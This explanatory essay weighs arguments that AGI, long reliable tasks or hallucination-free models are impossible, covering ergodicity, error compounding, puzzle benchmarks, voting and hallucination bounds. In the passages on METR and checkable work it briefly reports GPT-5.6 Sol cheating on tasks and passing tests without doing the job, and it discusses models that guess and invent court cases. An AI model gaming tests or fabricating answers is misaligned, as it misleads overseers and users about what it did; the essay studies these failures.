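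According to van Rooij and colleagues, existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, and seem human-like only because people test them too gently. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. A random string of a hundred letters is almost never something a person would say, while a chatbot's reply to an ordinary question usually is, so chatbots do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the standard concerns what happens as situations become more complex. But the theorem does not establish at what level of complexity a system must begin to fail, and that level could be far above anything people deal with.

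The theorem also treats human-like and human-level AI as the same thing. Ingenia's program is judged only on whether it does what a person might do. A system that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove, or that never makes a common arithmetic mistake, is less human-like as a result, but no less capable. Even a correct proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would not show that they cannot learn to do the work people do.

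### Ergodicity and a losing bet

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the limits of mathematics, not from the time that learning takes. They first set out the argument at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They restated it and answered their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer runs algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. In their sense of the term, a complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its environment, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. Without an adequate model, no algorithm can reproduce human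 intelligence, however fast the computer. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they do not claim that the mind is more than physical.

They express the argument formally in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]  as T → ∞

The left side is the average of some quantity X over time, and the right side is its average over all possible cases. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who roll it once each.

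Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in every round, with equal probability. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the bet seems to pay five per cent a round. But a player who keeps playing will win about half the rounds and lose the other half. The typical growth factor per round is therefore

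√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about five per cent. If four players start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the difference.

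### What a learner can get from a non-ergodic process

Machine learning relies on averages of this kind. Training looks for a function f that makes few errors on n known examples, and measures the errors by a loss ℓ:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer hopes that this average will be close to the expected loss on future cases. The standard guarantee of this assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always include some that the training distribution did not. If they are right, good results in training do not guarantee good results on future cases.

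But the lack of a guarantee that learning will succeed does not mean that it must fail. In the bet, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule that governs it is easy to learn. A program that records one player's wealth for a few hundred rounds and divides each figure by the one before will always get 1.5 or 0.6, about equally often. From this it can calculate that the typical player will be ruined, and how to avoid it. A player who stakes a quarter of her wealth each round and keeps the rest multiplies her total by 1.125 or 0.9, which gives a typical growth factor of √1.0125, or a gain of about 0.6 per cent a round. The program cannot predict the next result, but neither can a person.

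Some non-ergodic processes are even easier to predict. Suppose a box holds a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and somebody picks one without looking and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads will be either 0 or 1, while the average over many such people is ½, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a learner that knows the setup can predict every later toss after seeing one.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection. They say that the bet does not generalise to real complex systems, because a simple example still has recurring patterns. If so, their conclusion depends on a much stronger premise than non-ergodicity, namely that human life has too few lasting patterns for a machine to learn. They have not shown this, and language models are some evidence against it. They accept that these models capture most of the syntax of human language.

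Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. If so, acting intelligently in a complex world does not require a complete model of it, since no person has one. A machine might not need a complete model of the brain either. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without simulating them. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and disease can impair the mind by disturbing only part of the brain, and infer that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. But this shows only how much a brain depends on its own parts, and other designs may depend on different ones.

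### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

Critics have used two general results against Landgrebe and Smith. One comes from the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. They showed that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. For a function of one variable, two steep units, one switching on and the other cancelling it a little later, make a narrow block. Enough of these blocks, side by side and at different heights, can approximate any continuous curve. The critics argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it.

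Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find that network. They are right, and a similar caveat applies to the proofs of what transformers can compute. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on a bounded domain, whereas people face open-ended situations in which the right response keeps changing. This may be less of a problem than they think. The meaning of "it" changes during a conversation, but the rule for producing a sensible reply from everything said so far could stay the same.

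The other result is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which Deutsch proposed in 1985 as a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems exactly, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. Since the brain is a physical system, the critics conclude that a computer could in principle simulate it.

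Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. They say that the principle is a conjecture that current physics does not support. They also say that running the simulation would require the brain's equations, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and everything in the surroundings that affects those particles, and that nobody could measure all this. Finally, they say that even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment.

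The point about measurement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't rule out other methods, since evolution produced the brain without measuring anything. The last reply doesn't help their case, because a person also lives through only one course of events and cannot predict an open environment. A simulation with the same limits would still have human-level intelligence.

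Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, but they also say in their discussion that simulation may be possible in principle while the models remain unobtainable in practice. Their claim therefore depends on a forecast that people will never create the mathematics, or train the models, that AGI would need. This makes the claim harder to defend than its wording suggests.

### Contaminated benchmarks

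The critics' other evidence is that AI systems keep getting better at tests of reasoning and knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith answer that many of these benchmarks are unreliable, mainly because of contamination. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, since the model may then be relying on memorized text instead of reasoning.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in public software, on which the best systems scored around 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025. That test is harder and uses private code so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge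 that the harder tasks explain some of the gap.

They also describe a study in which commercial models could guess the wording of a wrong option that the testers had hidden from a multiple-choice question. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all circumstances. Some companies also inflated their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, by trying out many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

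This is good evidence that high scores can overstate ability, though one of the cited facts shows that scores can also understate it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the benchmark audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. They also write that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination.

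Contamination cannot explain success on a problem that nobody had solved. A new exam is a weaker test, because the people who set it know the answers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Another system solved a fourth, and together they matched the score of a silver medallist. For these problems, AlphaProof generated variants of the question and trained on them, so it was learning from material that had not existed before the contest. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis or the other conjectures that AI systems settled in late 2026. The Riemann proof came six weeks after the date on Landgrebe and Smith's essay.

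They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while their argument concerns open-ended situations. That is a fair reply for the argument as a whole, but the essay also predicts that machines will fail on sequences of tokens that were not in their training data. A new proof of a famous conjecture is such a sequence, so that prediction was wrong. The evidence they offer for it is a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, in which reasoning models failed at long versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. These puzzles also have fixed rules, so the study cannot support their view of complex systems if they dismiss success in mathematics for that reason.

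### What would count against each argument

The two groups disagree about what can vary. Van Rooij and colleagues allow any learning method, but require that the data come from human behaviour and that the time available grow at most polynomially. They also assume that cognition is computation, so that some program generates human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith let time and hardware vary, but hold fixed the kind of mathematics people can create. They would not guarantee Ingenia that a suitable program exists.

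Reinforcement learning casts doubt on an assumption both arguments make, that a system can learn only from a record of what people did. Landgrebe and Smith say that no training data could ever capture practical intelligence, the unconscious skill that guides most of what people do. But robots already learn to walk by trial and error in simulation, without any record of how people walk.

The AI-by-Learning theorem is a mathematical argument, so a mathematical objection should be able to defeat it, and Guerzhoy has raised one. It is much less clear what observation van Rooij and colleagues would accept as evidence against it. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. On that view, no test result could count against the theorem, because a failed test confirms it and a passed test was too easy.

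Landgrebe and Smith's argument is easier to prove wrong, because they predict that machines will fail tests that developers cannot optimise for and that use new, constantly changing data from complex environments. But they do not say how well a machine would have to do, or for how long, to refute them. One could give a machine and some newly hired people the same unfamiliar job in a business whose customers and rules keep changing, and compare them after a year. If the machine did as well as the people, it would be hard to maintain that machines cannot learn to handle such environments.

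## The claim that errors must pile up in long tasks

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a language model will almost certainly go wrong if its answer is long enough. The model writes one token at a time, and LeCun held that each token carries some risk of taking the answer off course. In his argument, however small that risk is, it accumulates as the answer gets longer.

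### LeCun's formula

Let e be the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers. In a post that *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004 per cent chance. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but wrote that it cannot eliminate the problem. He proposed giving up autoregressive models, which build an answer by repeatedly adding a token to what they have already written. He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar, where he called such models "doomed" in his slides, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

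The same formula also gives a more hopeful result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − e)

A model that fails on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without a failure. With the same odds, it can complete 693 steps if it fails on 0.1 per cent of them, and about 6,900 if it fails on 0.01 per cent. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, which looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, therefore makes the longest task the model can complete at those odds ten times longer. So even if LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on task length.

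### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The formula also assumes that one error ruins the whole answer, which is true of a password but not of an essay. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

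Suppose a model picks a good method in half its runs and makes no errors, while in the other half it picks a poor method and errs on 2 per cent of steps. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but its chance of getting 100 steps right is 57 per cent instead of 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps, the chance is 50 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions the constant error rate. It argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, where the model makes a real decision, and that the rest are nearly safe. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

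(1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is a good reason not to apply an error rate measured on hard tokens to every token. But if longer answers contain proportionally more key tokens, the chance of success still falls exponentially.

Recovery makes a bigger difference. Dziri and colleagues, who tested models on multiplication in 2023, also analysed a process that goes wrong with probability ε at each step and gets back on track with probability c. If s is the chance of being right after one step, the chance after the next is

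(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s)

Over many steps, the probability that the process is right settles at c/(c + ε), where ε is the chance of going wrong at each step and c is the chance of recovering from an error. If ε is 1 per cent and c is 10 per cent, the probability settles at about 91 per cent and stays there however long the process runs. Dziri and colleagues presented this as a limit on what models can do because they were thinking of recovery by luck, which is rare. A model that looks for its own mistakes could recover much more often.

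LeCun's argument also depends on what counts as an error. If e includes every wrong token, one error need not ruin the answer, because the model can go on to write that the last line was wrong and correct it. If e includes only errors that nothing later can repair, the chance of success is exactly

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the risk at that step if all has gone well so far. But then nobody knows how large these risks are, or whether they stay the same as the answer grows. The fact that a model writes one token at a time doesn't settle either question. People also write one word after another.

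### The Illusion of Thinking

Two years after LeCun's post, a group at Apple reported experiments that seemed to show models breaking down on long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
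- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each attempted every puzzle size 25 times. On the easiest puzzles, models without a reasoning mode did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

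Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Part of their evidence was that the models wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also found that including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Claude could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but it typically went wrong by the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

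Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a steady error rate per move produces a steep fall in the success rate. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning has broken down. The table shows what LeCun's formula predicts for a model that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
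| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A steady error rate doesn't explain the early failures on River Crossing, though, or why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

### The dispute over the puzzles

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors. Some of its objections were sound, however.

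One objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, so they had marked models as failing at something impossible. They withdrew those cases but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 and fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk solution does not. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. This objection doesn't explain the collapse, which came at seven to nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledged. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

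Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse, by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its highest-scoring token. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, since a model's top choice can also be wrong.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length could not be the problem, and the model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they began to struggle at four disks and often got stuck moving the same disks back and forth. But length alone did not determine how hard a puzzle was. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled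 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to succeed.

The remaining disagreement was about the test conditions. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Lawrence Chan of METR asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots have. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test reasoning, just as a teacher may ban software from an exam on integration. That is a fair choice for their purpose, but results from models working without tools cannot show what a complete AI system is unable to do.

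### Following a long plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan or because they slip while carrying out the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when the models did not write out their reasoning, even the best open model tested fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

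The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no mistakes, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. This may be because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a record full of them.

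*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect: the error rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the starting rate and c measures the influence of past errors. LeCun's formula therefore underestimates the error rate, at least after the first mistake. The effect makes recovery harder, but it doesn't apply to a run that has had no errors so far.

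Larger models were just as prone to copy their own mistakes, but reasoning models were not. Written reasoning also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that on tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On one set of visual puzzles, they still recovered only 23 per cent of the time, and on a logic test called LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often.

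Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, checked the shape of the decline directly. They ran three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. LeCun's formula fitted the results poorly. A better fit came from assuming that small inaccuracies in attention build up unnoticed until they are large enough to change a token. One version of their formula gives the accuracy on a task of length c as

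1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. Accuracy stays near 100 per cent at first, then drops, but its final decline is slower than exponential. If r is set so that accuracy is 37 per cent at length 100, as in LeCun's example, this formula gives almost 100 per cent at length 10, where LeCun's gives 90. At length 1,000 it gives 0.5 per cent, about a hundred times LeCun's figure. The general formula failed completely in one case, and either way very long tasks fail without correction. But Raju and Netrapalli's results suggest that accumulated noise, instead of a collapse of reasoning, can explain much of what the Apple group saw.

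### Checking and voting

Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.004 per cent. If a checker catches 99 per cent of the mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model redo any step it rejects, the error rate per step falls to about 0.01 per cent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises to 90 per cent.

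Voting can do the same without a checker. The system asks for the same step several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this to a model that is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Errors per step | 1,000 perfect steps | 1,048,575 perfect steps |
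|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 90% | effectively 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 99% |

The last column is the number of moves in a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, complete all of them without a mistake. Each call gave the model only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the new position. The calls left out the earlier history, so the model had no long record of mistakes to copy. An answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, which was enough because the model erred on far fewer than 1 per cent of steps.

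LeCun had said in the 2024 interview that generating many answers and selecting the best is "incredibly wasteful". Voting on small steps takes only a modest amount of extra computation. With a 1 per cent error rate and a required lead of four votes, the system makes about four calls per step, and the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on whole solutions would be harder, because two long solutions rarely match exactly.

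Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a particular step wrong 60 per cent of the time, always with the same wrong answer, requiring the winner to lead by four votes cuts the chance of a right answer from 40 per cent to 16. Meyerson and colleagues found that some steps were much more error-prone than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a very long answer about a simple move usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

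The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a million steps but doesn't show that it can plan them. Nobody knows how many useful tasks can be divided into such small steps. Still, a system built from an autoregressive model produced a correct answer far longer than LeCun's formula would allow for the same model without error correction.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

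Real work rarely comes in equal steps, so METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, the month of LeCun's post, and about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was an hour and three minutes. If it had failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the horizon would have been about four hours and 40 minutes. So it failed at short tasks more often than it would have at a constant rate, which suggests that many of its failures had causes other than the length of the task.

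The test no longer measures the newest models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that few of its tasks were beyond the latest models, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

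### Tasks without a cheap check

As LeCun said, a system with a fixed error rate and no way to correct its errors will fail if the task is long enough. So would people, but they get through long projects by reviewing their work, testing it and asking colleagues to look at it. How far an AI system can go therefore depends heavily on how easily its mistakes can be detected.

In formal mathematics, work is easy to check. The proof checker Lean, for example, went through all 17 million lines of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Software has tests, though a model can sometimes pass one without doing the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by cheating. Other work has no comparable check. If a model chooses the wrong question at the start of a research project, or misjudges what a client wants, every later step can be correct and the result still useless. Voting won't help if most of the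 votes reflect the same mistake, which may not become apparent until months later.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone, even if the agent notices them at once, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending a confidential file to a stranger. LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent is realistic for actions like these, so any check has to happen before the agent acts.

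## The claim that language models must always hallucinate

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were true. Unlike the errors that worried LeCun, it can appear in a one-line answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

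Some researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable, and others have argued that developers can avoid it or make it rare. The proofs define hallucination differently and rule out different goals, so they don't contradict each other.

### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination using a truth function f, which gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on some input. These differences include arithmetic mistakes and answering "I don't know" when that isn't the correct output.

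The proof uses a diagonal argument. It starts with any list of models that a computer could generate, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and numbers both the models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
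|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If there are more than two possible answers, Xu and colleagues can also choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models numbered up to that point. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

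No design, training data or prompt gets around this proof. But the proof defines the truth using the models' answers, whereas the capital of France does not depend on what any model says. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. That doesn't follow, because they show that for every model there is some truth function it gets wrong, not that the actual truth is such a function. The proof that human-like AI is infeasible to learn had the same gap between arbitrary data and real data. Some questions do have answers that depend on what a system says, such as what the program in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem will do, since it does the opposite of what the system predicts. But people rarely need such questions answered.

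*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain. Even if the truth were as unfavorable to the system as the proof requires, this worst-case result would not show how often users encounter errors.

A model that answers every question of up to 1,000 words correctly and every longer one wrongly is wrong about infinitely many questions. But if only one question in a million is longer than 1,000 words, the model makes, on average, one error per million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can make the probability of an error as low as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The paper accepts the diagonal argument and strengthens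 it, showing that there is a single set of correct answers for which every possible model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

Suzuki and colleagues' positive result assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it could require an absurdly large amount of data. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee developers a low error rate. But it supports the paper's main point, that when a model hallucinates in practice, the cause is its data or algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

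### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) establishes a limit more relevant to real models. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, which nobody can work out from a rule. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because it follows from a rule.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true. Most are about famous people such as Ilse Marant, an invented singer whose birthday appears thousands of times. But 20 million are about people like Tom Arbel, an invented baker whose birthday appears only once, in an obituary. If we removed any one of those 20 million statements, the rest of the training set wouldn't contain that person's birthday. Since they make up 20 per cent of the total, we can estimate that about 20 per cent of future statements from the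 same source will give birthdays that aren't in the training set. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

A model that predicts such text well has to give some probability to new birthdays. About 20 per cent of the statements it generates will therefore give birthdays that were not in its data. It cannot work out the dates, and a guess is right only one time in 365, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The model may still give Tom Arbel's birthday correctly. Its errors are about people missing from the data, and the facts that appear once only indicate how many such people there are.

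This reasoning assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards this, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to a group of statements could lower its loss by rescaling. Their bound is

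hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here m is the share of the n training documents whose fact appears only once, F is the number of true statements of this kind, and H is the number of possible false ones. The bound holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets if the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

For birthdays this bound guarantees nothing. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 per cent, which is far more than the 20 per cent it is subtracted from. The bound is useful only where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as with claims about who ate what, where and why. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that does cover the example:

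error rate ≥ m − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million statements and m at 20 per cent, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. They also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than 20 per cent.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by experiment. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations showed that more novelty in the training set leads to more hallucination, as predicted, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models and datasets. Miao and Kearns could also reduce hallucination by deliberately making a model less calibrated, so that it concentrated on facts it had learned well.

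Kalai and Vempala warned that their theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because developers train models further after pretraining, which makes them less calibrated. They also found no statistical reason for models to invent references to articles, since most articles are mentioned many times. The same is probably true of published court cases. So when a model made up the cases that lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing, the cause was more likely something else, such as the model's limited capacity to store its training data.

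### Telling valid answers from invalid ones

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument from rare facts to errors of every kind, by comparing generation with a simpler task. A classifier sees a statement that is equally likely to be valid text or a random error, and has to say which it is. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

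generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

The proof looks at the two ways in which the classifier can fail:

- It can accept an error. The model generates each error it accepts with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the weight of 1/(2E) that the error has in the test.
- It can reject a valid statement. A calibrated model gives everything it rejects about as much total probability as those statements have in real text. The valid ones among them can take up at most V/E of that, so the rest goes to errors.

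A pretrained model will therefore make mistakes wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Sometimes this is because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, and sometimes because the model is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Better models can remove errors of this second kind.

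Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training after pretraining. Their counterexample to the wider claim is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer the questions it has stored, do sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never state a falsehood. It would not be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it would say "I don't know" more often than people usually write it. But it could judge correctly which of its answers to trust, which is the kind of calibration that users care about. The same program hallucinates on almost every question under Xu and colleagues' definition.

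### Why models go on guessing

Chatbots still make things up after much further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer.

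They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 75 per cent means a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90 per cent means a penalty of 9.

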